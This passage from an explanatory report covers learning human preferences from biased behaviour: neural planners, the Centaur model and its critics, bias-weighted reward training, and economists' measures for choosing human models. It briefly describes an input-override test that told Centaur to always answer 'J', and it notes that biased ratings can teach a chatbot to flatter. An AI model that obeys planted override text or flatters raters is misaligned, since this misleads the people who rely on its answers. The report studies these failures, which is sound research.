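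What people say will therefore conflict with what they do, and a learner needs a way to resolve these conflicts. In 2018, Shah knew of no work that tried to do this. People's reports seem most useful for mistakes they recognize once someone points them out, and least useful where thoughtful people disagree about whether something is a mistake.

### Uncertainty as a safeguard

An assistant could also use several models of human choice and act carefully when they disagree. For example, the free coin flip that pays $8 or nothing is worth $4 to someone who merely dislikes losses and −$1 to someone who dislikes gambling. If both models are equally likely, accepting is worth $1.50 on average. Asking the person first is better, even if it causes $0.20 worth of annoyance, because the assistant then accepts only when the flip is worth $4. That happens half the time, so asking is worth 0.5 × $4 − $0.20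 = $1.80 on average.

This caution lasts only as long as the assistant expects to learn something. If two human models predict the same answer to every question, asking has no value, and the assistant goes back to accepting for an average of $1.50. Shah makes the more general point that once a system has used all the available evidence, it averages over the remaining possibilities and maximizes the result, which is again a single reward function that may be wrong. If the list omits the true human model, more evidence can also make the system confident in a false one.

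Another kind of caution is to optimize less. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of ordinary actions instead of searching for the best one. This reduces the damage from a slightly wrong reward function, but gives up some of the advantage of a capable system.

### Which premises survive

The first premise is sound as a claim about all human behavior, since nobody has a principled way of knowing when a list is complete. But a list has to cover only the errors that would change the system's decisions, so the premise matters less than it seems to. The designer of a route planner can check whether a list covers those errors, but nobody knows in advance which decisions a system that may do anything will make.

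The second premise is too broad. If an error favors different options on different occasions, a lower β can account for it. The premise holds for errors that are consistently in one direction, such as refusing good bets.

The third premise needs rewording because behavior can show that a model is wrong, as when someone who supposedly hates gambling eagerly takes a free coin flip. But without further assumptions, behavior can't show whether the model left out an error the person makes or something the person wants. Reworded this way, the premise follows directly from the theorem, and neither favoring simple explanations nor assuming that people are generally competent gets around it.

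The fourth premise is weak for a film recommender that users can ignore, but strong for a system that makes decisions people can't check or reverse.

A hand-written list of biases can't be enough for value learning on its own. Adding entries improves predictions and prevents particular misreadings, but it doesn't supply a standard for what counts as a mistake. The most promising source for that standard is people's considered judgments of their own choices, though those judgments are incomplete and sometimes inconsistent.

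## Can the biases be learned from data instead?

A developer who can't list every bias could train a neural network on human behavior and use the network as the human model. The impossibility theorem still applies, so the training also needs some information about what people want or how competent they are.

### Learning how a person plans

Shah and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 by using a neural network as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward for each square, and outputs the probability of each move from each square. Its layers roughly compute the planning equation for V(s), but with adjustable weights, so training can change the calculation to match a biased person's planning.

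If the researchers know the rewards, they can adjust the network's weights until it reproduces the person's moves. If they already have the weights, they can adjust the rewards instead until the moves match.

To get around the theorem, Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Each of their two algorithms needs one more assumption:

1. The first algorithm assumes that the researchers know the rewards in some tasks. It trains the network on 7,000 of these tasks, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others.
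2. The second assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned optimally, and five had planning biases such as myopia, overconfidence or hyperbolic discounting. Another six were copies of these with Boltzmann noise added. The score was the reward a perfect planner would earn by relying on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

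| Method | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choices | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann-rational choices | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| First algorithm (some rewards known) | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Second algorithm (person close to optimal) | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimal choices | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

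Both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions on average. The gains were clearest for noisy hyperbolic discounters, for whom the first algorithm scored about 99% and the Boltzmann assumption about 76%. But for people without noise, learning the biases was no better than assuming there were none. For noisy overconfident people, the first algorithm did slightly worse than the Boltzmann assumption.

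The last row shows how much using a neural network lowers the score. For the optimal person, an exact calculation of the best plan scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the first algorithm and 88.5% for the second. (The text of the paper gives 86.2% for the second, but its table lists that figure under a variant that alternates between training the network and the rewards.) The exact planner also beat both algorithms for the five biased people without noise, even though its human model was wrong for all of them. For those five, the network's approximate planning lowered the scores more than ignoring the bias did.

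Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss "dwarfed" the benefit of learning biases. That conclusion is fair for people without noise but too pessimistic overall, because the exact planner scored only 9% for the person whose only flaw was Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues didn't report results for an exact planner tuned to noisy choices, which would have been the fairest comparison.

They favored using known biases to structure the human model and data to fill in the rest. They noted that if a designer knew all of a person's biases, using that knowledge would clearly be better than learning from scratch. The data requirements are another reason to build in known biases. The algorithms used 8,000 complete policies from each simulated person, which no real person could supply, and real people probably have different habits for different tasks.

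### The best predictor inferred the worst rewards

Shah and colleagues also ran the second algorithm without its first stage, so the network no longer started out as a good planner. Its score fell to 2.6%, which means the inferred rewards were almost useless. Yet this version was the best at predicting people's moves when the walls changed and the rewards stayed the same. It predicted 69% of moves correctly on average, compared with 61% for the full algorithm. The exact planner predicted only 24%. (Several moves are often equally good, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the planner misunderstood the person's goal.)

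The network and the rewards had compensated for each other's errors. A developer who chose among these versions by predictive accuracy would have picked the one whose rewards least matched what people wanted. More data wouldn't necessarily help, since a wrong planner and wrong rewards can together predict choices more accurately without either becoming correct.

### Neural networks with theories inside

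For choices between gambles, researchers can train models on real people's choices. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) introduced a large online collection with over 240,000 judgments. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues analyzed 9,831 problems from it in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). Thomas and colleagues later found that the collection transfers poorly to laboratory choices.

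Peterson and colleagues took the kind of intermediate approach that Shah and colleagues had recommended, keeping the structure of a classic theory and using a neural network only for the parts that economists usually write by hand. They then relaxed the structure step by step.

| What the model could learn | Problems where it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| A curve for the value of money | 81.4% |
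| Curves for the value of money and the weight of probabilities | 82.3% |
| Any function of the two gambles | 84.8% |
| A mixture of classic theories | 84.2% |

The learned curves closely resembled those economists had proposed, but the overweighting of small probabilities was much weaker than in most applications of prospect theory. The largest improvement came from letting the amounts in one gamble affect how people valued the other, which fits the evidence that loss aversion depends on the surrounding bets.

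However, small gains in accuracy don't show which theory is right. In *Over precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, Srivastava and Sifar (2022) find the success of the most accurate models surprising, given that risky choices are partly random.

The mixture in the last row is the most useful for reward inference because a modeler can read it. Simplified, it gives a gamble the value:

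V = Σ [s·u₁(x) + (1 − s)·u₂(x)] · [t·w₁(p) + (1 − t)·w₂(p)]

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x and their probabilities p. The curve u₁ treats gains and losses alike, while u₂ weights losses more heavily than gains. The curve w₁ leaves probabilities unchanged, while w₂ gives small ones extra weight. Two small networks take both gambles as input and output the shares s and t.

Suppose u₁ takes money at face value and u₂ does the same but doubles losses. The mixture then has a loss aversion coefficient of λ = 2 − s. At s = 0.8, λ is 1.2 and the coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10 has a positive value. At s = 0.2, λ is 1.8 and the value is negative. The best predictors of s were the largest and smallest possible outcomes and how much the outcomes varied, so in this model a person's λ depends on the pair of gambles they face.

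One part of the mixture may describe the participants' carelessness instead of their preferences. When one gamble is better than the other in every outcome, the model does not use the curves and predicts a fixed chance of choosing the worse one. Thomas and colleagues found evidence of guessing among online workers, which suggests that this chance would be lower in a laboratory.

The approach also needs a lot of data. With as few problems as earlier experiments had used, theories written by people predicted better than the neural networks. Thousands of varied problems are easy to generate for gambles, but much harder for choices about careers or medical treatment.

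### A language model trained on experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) extended the data-driven approach to any experiment that can be written as text. They collected transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices, in a dataset called Psych-101. They then trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the participants' choices, and called the result Centaur.

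Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants it had not seen in training. It gave their actual choices a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for specialized cognitive models and 56% for Llama without the extra training (geometric means, calculated from the average log-likelihoods). Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment. It also predicted well when a familiar task had a new cover story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. It did better than Llama on logic problems, a type of task missing from its training data.

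Part of Centaur's lead may come from how Binz and colleagues set up the comparison. They gave each specialized model one set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could use a participant's earlier choices to adapt to that person.

Critics have questioned what these predictions show. Namazova, Musslick and colleagues (2025) distinguish between predicting a participant's next choice and producing a whole sequence of choices unaided. A model can do well on the first by relying on the participant's own recent answers. Binz and colleagues ran the second, harder test in three tasks and found broadly humanlike results. But skeptics pointed out that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times (O'Grady, 2025).

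Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step toward a unified model of behavior without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same answers through different processes.

Reward inference doesn't require a humanlike process, but it does require the model to respond correctly when a person's wants change. Centaur has no separate input for wants. The nearest thing is the instructions, which often tell participants what earns points. Psych-101 is therefore a large collection of tasks with roughly known rewards, which is what Shah and colleagues' first algorithm needs. A learner could in principle write each candidate reward r into the instructions and compare how well it explains a choice c:

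P(r | c) ∝ P(c | instructions describing r) × P(r)

If Centaur gave the choice a probability of 80% under one reward and 40% under another, observing the choice would double the learner's odds in favor of the first. If the probability were 64% under both, the odds would stay the same.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, give reason to worry about the second case. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed its input in three ways:

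| Change to the input | Tasks where Centaur still beat the specialized models |
|---|---|
| Delete the instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Replace the instructions with an order to always answer "J" | 4 of 4 |
| Delete everything except the participant's answers | 2 of 4 |

If Centaur had answered "J" as instructed, its predictions would have been far from what people did. It seems to have used patterns in the rest of the transcript instead, such as whether a participant tends to repeat an answer.

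Centaur predicted better with the original instructions than with any of the altered versions, so the instructions did have some effect. An instruction to ignore everything else is also an odd test for a model fine-tuned only on ordinary experiments. Still, high accuracy on Psych-101 is poor evidence that Centaur would correctly predict how someone's behavior would change if they wanted something different. Participants may also care about things the instructions don't mention, such as finishing early, so even the "known" rewards are approximate.

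### Automated search for readable models

A large network can also help researchers find a simpler model they can inspect. Binz and colleagues tried this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. The resulting hypothesis was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

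This rule fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study, but worse than Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule got wrong. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, a one-line formula that fitted the data as well as Centaur did.

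By 2026, researchers had automated much more of this process. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, ran a system that starts with two theories and repeats four steps:

1. A language model designs experiments on which the two theories disagree.
2. Centaur answers in place of human participants.
3. A language model judges which theory fits the answers better.
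4. A language model rewrites the weaker theory as a new program.

They ran 25 cycles on choices between two products with up to five numerical features, some more reliable than others. They then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The better theory had a typical error of 14 percentage points in predicting the share of people who would choose a product, compared with 33 and 40 points for the starting theories. Theories developed by the same process with human participants did slightly better, at 13 points, but those same ten experiments had been used to develop them.

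The result shows that an imperfect simulator can produce theories that hold for people. However, the starting theories were easy to beat. One uses only the most reliable feature on which the products differ, and the other counts the features on which each product is better. Neither accounts for the size of the differences. Jagadish and colleagues also note that the task resembled Centaur's training data and gave no feedback. They recommend switching to human participants when the theories start to agree or the experiments become unfamiliar.

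Automated search can also produce needlessly complicated theories. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes a system with one component that rejects models with an invalid structure and another that removes redundant parameters. The system found models that predicted about as well as specialized ones in three tasks. Removing redundant parameters also addresses the difficulty of estimating λ when another parameter can have the same effect.

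Removing a model's redundant parameters doesn't rule out rival models. According to *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), a key challenge for these methods is that a search can find different programs that no behavioral test can distinguish.

Even if we found the one correct program, we still wouldn't know which part of the behavior is a mistake. In the better of Jagadish and colleagues' final theories, people check features in order of reliability. A large enough difference on one feature can settle the choice, and otherwise they add up all the features. Suppose a shopper following this rule buys a laptop because of its battery life and never looks at the weight. They may care little about weight, or they may care but have stopped looking too soon. An assistant should ignore weight in the first case and consider it in the second, but the program predicts the same purchase in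 both.

Asking people for their reasons could help. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) used language models to classify the reasons people wrote down for choosing between gambles. In 95% of cases, the reasons implied the choice the person had made. These reasons also gave a simpler account of how people decided than reasons inferred from choices alone. A shopper who says "I forgot to check the weight" gives the assistant information that no purchase record contains. But people can invent a reason to fit a choice they have already made, so the 95% agreement doesn't show that the stated reasons led to the choices.

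The reasons varied more with the problem than with the person. Like the mixture model's changing λ, this suggests that a model of human choice should give at least as much weight to the situation as to stable individual traits.

### Biased ratings in language model training

Standard preference training for language models, with its single fixed β, does little of this. For each comparison, as Horter and colleagues describe it, developers train the reward model to reduce this loss:

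loss = −ln[1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))]

The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, whatever the rater's reason for choosing it. The formula has no term for length, order or any other bias. KTO draws on prospect theory, but it doesn't correct the ratings for bias either.

Horter and colleagues cite work that adjusts β for a rater's expertise, or for how hard a comparison seems, judging by signals such as the time spent on it. These adjustments identify ratings that are likely to be noisy, but not the direction of an error.

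Horter and colleagues' own method sets β from D, a language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the probability at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a probability of 0.2 gives 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95, and a probability of 0.8 gives 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05. In their larger experiment, Horter and colleagues used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, which comes close to deleting the suspect comparisons:

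| Probability of bias, D | β with k = 10, θ = 0.5 | β with k = 30, θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | under 0.0001 |

Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If every choice has a β of 1, the best-fitting reward model scores the correct answer 1.1 points below the biased one. If the biased choices instead have a β of 0.05 and the correct choice has a β of 0.95, it scores the correct answer about 2.6 points above the biased one.

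Horter and colleagues tested the method on CogBias and BRU, two existing sets of questions designed to trigger biases. CogBias covers 29 biases without stereotyping, which they removed, and BRU covers eight. They turned each question into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a language model on the resulting rewards and measured how often it gave the correct answer.

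| Language model | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 42% | about 41% |
| Trained with a fixed β | about 2% | 9% to 10% |
| Trained with an adjusted β | 68% | 49% |

Every fixed β tested, from 0.1 to 1, gave nearly the same bad result, as one would expect if a fixed β mostly rescales the rewards and leaves the biased answer ahead. The adjusted β made a large difference, though guessing between the two answers would already score 50% on CogBias. The BRU test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the original model on it wasn't statistically significant.

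The method depends on whether the judging model recognizes the bias. For the 21 CogBias biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with training on a fixed β. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The CogBias judge was a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and a stronger one would probably recognize more biases.

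These experiments involved no human raters, so they can't show how often real ratings are biased or whether the judge would detect that bias. They also used fixed lists of biases, and every question had a correct answer. For CogBias, Horter and colleagues used 20 labeled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it was consistently wrong. Developers would have no such labels for a bias that nobody had named.

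Ordinary ratings often have no correct answer either. To score CogBias, the judge compared the two answers and picked the more biased one without knowing how the rater had decided. Suppose a rater prefers cautious investment advice because losing their savings would hurt them far more than doubling the money would help. A judge that labels the cautious answer as loss aversion would give this rating almost no weight, even though it accurately reflects what the rater wants.

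Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. They reply that the method reinterprets people only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have found that people choose less rationally. But the evidence on loss aversion shows how hard it is to identify those situations.

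## How can a modeler decide which biases to include?

A modeler rarely has enough data to estimate twenty bias parameters, so the human model can include only a few biases. Economists face a similar choice between theories of decision-making. Drew Fudenberg, an economist at MIT, and several colleagues have recently developed three measures for comparing them.

### Three scores for a human model

Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in behavior that a model captures. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define it as:

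completeness = (naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

They applied it to 8,906 prices that 179 students in Zurich put on 50 lotteries. Their naive rule predicts that everyone prices a lottery at its average payoff. To estimate the lowest achievable error, they predicted each price from the average that other students gave for the same lottery. No model that uses only the prizes and the odds can do much better.

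The mean squared error was 103.81 for the naive rule, 67.38 for prospect theory and 65.58 for the lookup table, so the completeness of prospect theory is:

(103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 0.95

Expected utility theory, which has no probability weighting, scored 0.11. In another area of psychology, the best model tested of how people make up "random" coin flips scored only 0.24.

Prospect theory can score 0.95 without predicting individuals well. Its typical error was about 8 Swiss francs (the square root of 67.38), almost entirely because the model used the same parameters for all students, who priced the same lottery differently. The score also applies only to these lotteries, which all had two possible outcomes.

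A model can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, check for this by fitting the model to made-up data. Restrictiveness measures how much behavior a model rules out:

restrictiveness = model's average error on made-up data / baseline's average error on made-up data

A model's restrictiveness is 0 if it fits all the made-up data exactly and 1 if it fits no better than the baseline. Suppose a person prices two lottery tickets, and the made-up data contain every pair of prices from $0 to $10 equally often. The baseline guesses $5 for both tickets. One model requires only that the second ticket be worth at least as much as the first. It fits half of the pairs exactly, and its best fit for each of the rest is to set both prices to the pair's average. Its squared error, summed over both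 tickets, averages 4.2. That is a quarter of the baseline's 16.7, so its restrictiveness is 0.25. A model that requires the two prices to be equal has a restrictiveness of 0.5.

On the 25 Zurich lotteries that involve only gains, prospect theory scored 0.28 for restrictiveness, even though the made-up prices already had to rise with the prizes and the odds. It would remove about 72% of the baseline's error on arbitrary prices of this kind, which makes the 95% on real prices less impressive. But a theory that rules out more behavior can still fit real prices poorly. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people especially dislike outcomes worse than the lottery's value to them, scored 0.47 for restrictiveness but only 0.27 for completeness.

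The two scores together show which parameters are worth having. An earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), which averages the errors slightly differently, gives these figures:

| What the model can adjust | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Value curve, sensitivity and elevation | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Sensitivity and elevation | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Value curve and sensitivity | 0.84 | 0.43 |
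| Value curve only | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Adding sensitivity to probabilities (γ) to a model with only the value curve raises completeness from 0.18 to 0.84. Adding the value curve to a model that already has both weighting parameters raises completeness by only 0.04 and lowers restrictiveness by 0.20. The published version identifies γ as the parameter that improves predictions most relative to the flexibility it adds.

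Flexibility does more harm in reward inference than in economics. If a human model can explain a choice equally well under every reward by adjusting its bias parameters, the choice is no evidence about what the person wants. Restrictiveness scores also depend on the task. Prospect theory's score rose to 0.57 for lotteries with three outcomes and 0.83 for those with six. In *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, Fudenberg, Gao and You also found that models look more restrictive over a continuous range of situations than over a short list. A modeler should therefore compare candidate models on the same set of questions.

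### Predicting in a new setting

Transfer performance is how well a model predicts in a setting other than the one that supplied its data. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, use two ratios:

normalized transfer error = error in the new setting / lowest error of any model refitted there

transfer deterioration = error in the new setting / error of the same model refitted there

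Suppose a model fitted to students' choices is off by $6 when it predicts pensioners' choices. Refitted to the pensioners, it would be off by $5, and the best available model would be off by $4. The normalized transfer error is 6/4 = 1.5, and the transfer deterioration is 6/5 = 1.2. Collecting data from pensioners to refit the model would therefore reduce the error a little, and switching to a better model would reduce it more.

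Andrews and colleagues compared prospect theory with two machine learning methods on lottery prices from 44 groups of people. When they trained and tested on the same group, both methods beat prospect theory and expected utility in 38 of the 44 groups, but prospect theory's error averaged only 1.06 times that of a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. When they trained on one group and tested on another, the middle 90% of normalized transfer errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

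The machine learning methods seem to do badly mainly when the lotteries change. When Andrews and colleagues used only a study in which 30 groups had priced nearly the same lotteries, these methods transferred about as well as the less flexible models. So the main problem doesn't seem to be that they learn quirks of one group that don't hold for others.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose people price a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $10 at $3. A value curve with an exponent of 0.58 and a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery both fit this price exactly. If another group prices the same ticket at $4, both models are off by $1. Now suppose a new ticket pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people price it at $11. The value curve predicts about $10.90, but the decision tree still predicts $3.

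A preference learner constantly encounters options that are missing from its data, which is a strong reason to give a learned model of human choice some structure from theory. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several studies have found economic models to be nearly complete, though machine learning might outperform them with more data.

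### What borrowed parameters cost

These scores assume that the modeler can fit the parameters to people's choices. Many modelers take the parameters from published studies instead. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) used the Zurich students' prices for gains to measure how much this reduces accuracy. The baseline was the midpoint between the two prizes, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. A negative score means that the model predicted worse than guessing the midpoint.

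| Source of the parameters | Completeness of prospect theory | Completeness of expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to other students in the experiment | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Drawn from the spread of published estimates | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Drawn at random from the usual allowed range | −0.50 | −0.21 |

Adding probability weighting raises completeness by 0.36 with fitted parameters and by 0.12 with published values, but makes the predictions worse with arbitrary values. A bias can therefore be worth including if the modeler has data from the target group, but hardly worth including otherwise. The 0.12 may be slightly too high, because the Zurich study is one of the 166 papers in the meta-analysis that produced the published values. Einsiedler found that the published values were less suitable for losses than for gains.

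### Averaging over several human models

A modeler who can't tell which human model is right doesn't have to pick one. In Bayesian model averaging, the learner gives each candidate model m a starting weight P(m) and updates it after seeing the choices D:

P(m | D) ∝ P(D | m) × P(m)

P(D | m) is the probability that the model gave to those choices in advance, averaged over all the rewards and parameter values it allows. If one model gives each of ten choices a probability of 0.6 and another gives each 0.5, the odds in favor of the first rise by a factor of (0.6/0.5)¹⁰, or about 6. The odds tend to fall automatically for a model with an unnecessary parameter, because it spreads its probability over many patterns of behavior that never occurred.

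The learner then values each possible action a by averaging over the models:

value of a = Σ P(m | D) × (value of a if m is right)

Einsiedler's results suggest that averaging the predictions of many candidate models can work much better than guessing at one. A random draw of prospect theory's parameters scored −0.50 on average, but the average of the predictions from many such draws scored 0.81, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Averaging can't remove an error that all the candidates share, which may be why the same procedure scored only 0.30 with expected utility. A modeler who has data from the target group does better by fitting the parameters, which scored 0.97.

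That test was about predicting prices. When two models differ on what the person wants but predict the same behavior, the weights never move from their starting values. Suppose a client keeps turning down investments with an even chance of gaining $1,500 or losing $1,000. Both of the learner's models explain this with λ = 2, but the extra weight on losses is a mistake in one model and part of what the client wants in the other. The modeler gives the "mistake" model a starting weight of 0.7. The table shows what an assistant would do with various investments that have an even chance of losing $1,000.

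| Possible gain | Value if a mistake | Value if a want | Weighted average | Commit to the likelier model | Average the models | Act only if both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $900 | −$50 | −$550 | −$200 | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| $1,200 | +$100 | −$400 | −$50 | Invest | Decline | Ask |
| $1,500 | +$250 | −$250 | +$100 | Invest | Invest | Ask |
| $2,400 | +$700 | +$200 | +$550 | Invest | Invest | Invest |

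An assistant that averages the two models avoids the $1,200 investment because the possible harm is four times the possible benefit. It still makes the $1,500 investment, which the client would have refused and which has a 30% chance of being against their interests. An assistant that acts only when both models agree leaves that decision to the client.

This caution does little harm if asking is easy and the money is safe in the meantime. It is harmful if the client is hard to reach and inflation is reducing the value of their savings, because doing nothing is then also risky. The rule also blocks any action that even one model doesn't support, so an assistant with fifty candidate models would hardly ever act. And two models can support the same action and both be wrong, for instance if the client is refusing because they need the money for a house next month.

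### Five questions to ask about a bias

A modeler can put each candidate bias through these questions in order:

1. Does the effect appear in the target task? A small pilot with the actual users is better evidence than a large study of a different task. If the effect doesn't appear, leave it out.
2. Is its direction stable? If it favors different options on different occasions, a lower β may be enough. If the direction depends on a known condition, the model has to include that condition.
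3. Can the modeler estimate its size for this person or group? If only the group's average is available, use a range around it for each person.
4. Does including it change the inferred reward or the action? Run the learner with the bias at both ends of its plausible range. If the assistant does the same thing either way, leave the bias out.
5. Can the modeler tell it apart from a want? If not, keep one model in which it is a mistake and one in which it is a want, and ask the person when the models disagree.

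A modeler can leave out a bias if the answer to the first or fourth question is "no". A "no" to any of the others affects how to include it. It can help to try the fourth question early with rough guesses, since there is no point in measuring a bias precisely if it never affects the result.

The tables below apply the questions to five biases in two tasks. The entries are the author's assessment, based on the evidence in earlier sections, not published ratings. In the first task, a system infers someone's attitude to risk from their investments.

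| Bias | In this task? | Stable direction? | Measurable size? | Changes the action? | Separable from a want? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Sometimes, when the person names an amount | Yes, toward the number | For a group | Rarely | Partly, since a price can be informative | Leave out |
| Loss aversion | Yes | No, many people are loss tolerant | Roughly, with many choices | Yes | Not from choices alone | Include, with a range for each person |
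| Probability insensitivity | Yes, with stated odds | Yes, with stated odds | For a group, imprecisely | Yes, for rare, large outcomes | Partly, by showing sample outcomes | Include for stated odds only |
| Present bias | Weakly, for money | Mostly | For a group | Rarely for risk, often for saving | Partly, by asking well in advance | Leave out |
| Confirmation bias | Probably | Yes, toward existing beliefs | Not reliably | Yes, if the person ignores bad news | Partly, by asking what they expect | Ask about beliefs instead |

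Loss aversion is worth including even though it fails two of the questions. Leaving it out means assuming that everyone weighs losses and gains equally (λ = 1), which can change whether an assistant recommends stocks or a savings account.

In the second task, a developer trains a reward model on people's ratings of AI answers.

| Bias | In this task? | Stable direction? | Measurable size? | Changes the action? | Separable from a want? | Decision |
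|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Probably, if raters see another score | Yes, toward the score | Yes, by varying the score | Yes, if answers have different anchors | Yes, if the score is random | Hide the score |
| Loss aversion | Unlikely, with nothing to lose | Unknown | No | Unlikely | No | Leave out |
| Probability insensitivity | Only for answers about risks | Probably | Not yet | Rarely | Partly | Leave out |
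| Present bias | Possibly, if raters favor quick satisfaction | Probably | Yes, with a second rating later | Yes | Partly | Collect later ratings |
| Confirmation bias | Probably | Yes, toward the rater's own view | Yes, if raters give their views first | Yes, it can teach a chatbot to flatter | Mainly on checkable facts | Include if the views are on record |

The entries for confirmation bias are the least certain in both tables. Biechy and colleagues tested their equation for the bias only on simulated users, and few studies have directly measured it in ratings of AI answers. If raters' views are evenly split, the bias may largely cancel out in the average rating, but it won't if most raters lean the same way.

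The second table contains little that a developer would borrow from studies of gambles. An answer's length and screen position are better candidates than any of these five biases, because the developer can vary both and measure their effects on the actual raters.

### Changing the question instead

Several of the decisions in the tables avoid the bias instead of modeling it. In the earlier example, a person would pay $50 for a keyboard after seeing a price of $80. Under the weighted average, the price they would have stated without the anchor is about $47 if w = 0.1 and $30 if w = 0.4, so a modeler who doesn't know this person's w can only narrow the price to a $17 range. Hiding the $80 until the person has answered takes almost no effort and doesn't require an estimate of w.

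A learner can also choose which kind of question to ask. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it could request a demonstration or a comparison, and picked whichever it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Demonstrations were more informative when people were close to rational, and comparisons were when people made many errors, even if they were equally error-prone in both. One likely reason is that the learner can choose two very different options to compare. With β = 0.5, a person picks the better option 62% of the time if it is one point better, but 95% if it is six points better.

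The learner needs a realistic β to make this switch. If β is set as if people give good demonstrations, the learner keeps requesting them and draws the wrong conclusions from them. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise against the common routine of always starting with demonstrations and using comparisons afterward.

Some changes to a question replace one distortion with another. In the prospect theory estimates that Imai and colleagues collected, lists that vary the odds from row to row are associated with higher sensitivity to probabilities than lists of sure amounts. But a fair number of the estimates from the lists that vary the odds show oversensitivity. Asking people directly for a price is associated with lower weights on the chance of winning. These comparisons between studies give no reason to treat any one format as neutral.

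Changing the question usually takes less work than correcting the answers when the developer controls the question, the bias comes from a feature that nobody needs (such as an irrelevant number), and people differ too much for a single correction. The clearest case is randomizing the order of two answers, which doesn't require the developer to know whether raters favor the first or the second. Rewording is less dependable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that one of their questions shifted people toward the wrong kind of judgment. A developer can check a new wording by giving it to half of the raters and comparing their answers with those of the other half.

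When the data already exist, as with ten years of someone's trades, a modeler has to correct for the bias. Correction may also be better when the feature that causes the bias is part of the decision. The students in Schwaiger and colleagues' experiments invested more when they made decisions and saw results less often. An assistant that showed clients only ten-year results might lead them to buy more stocks, but those clients would still have to live through the bad years. The assistant could instead show them both yearly and ten-year results, and ask anyone whose answer changes which answer it should use.
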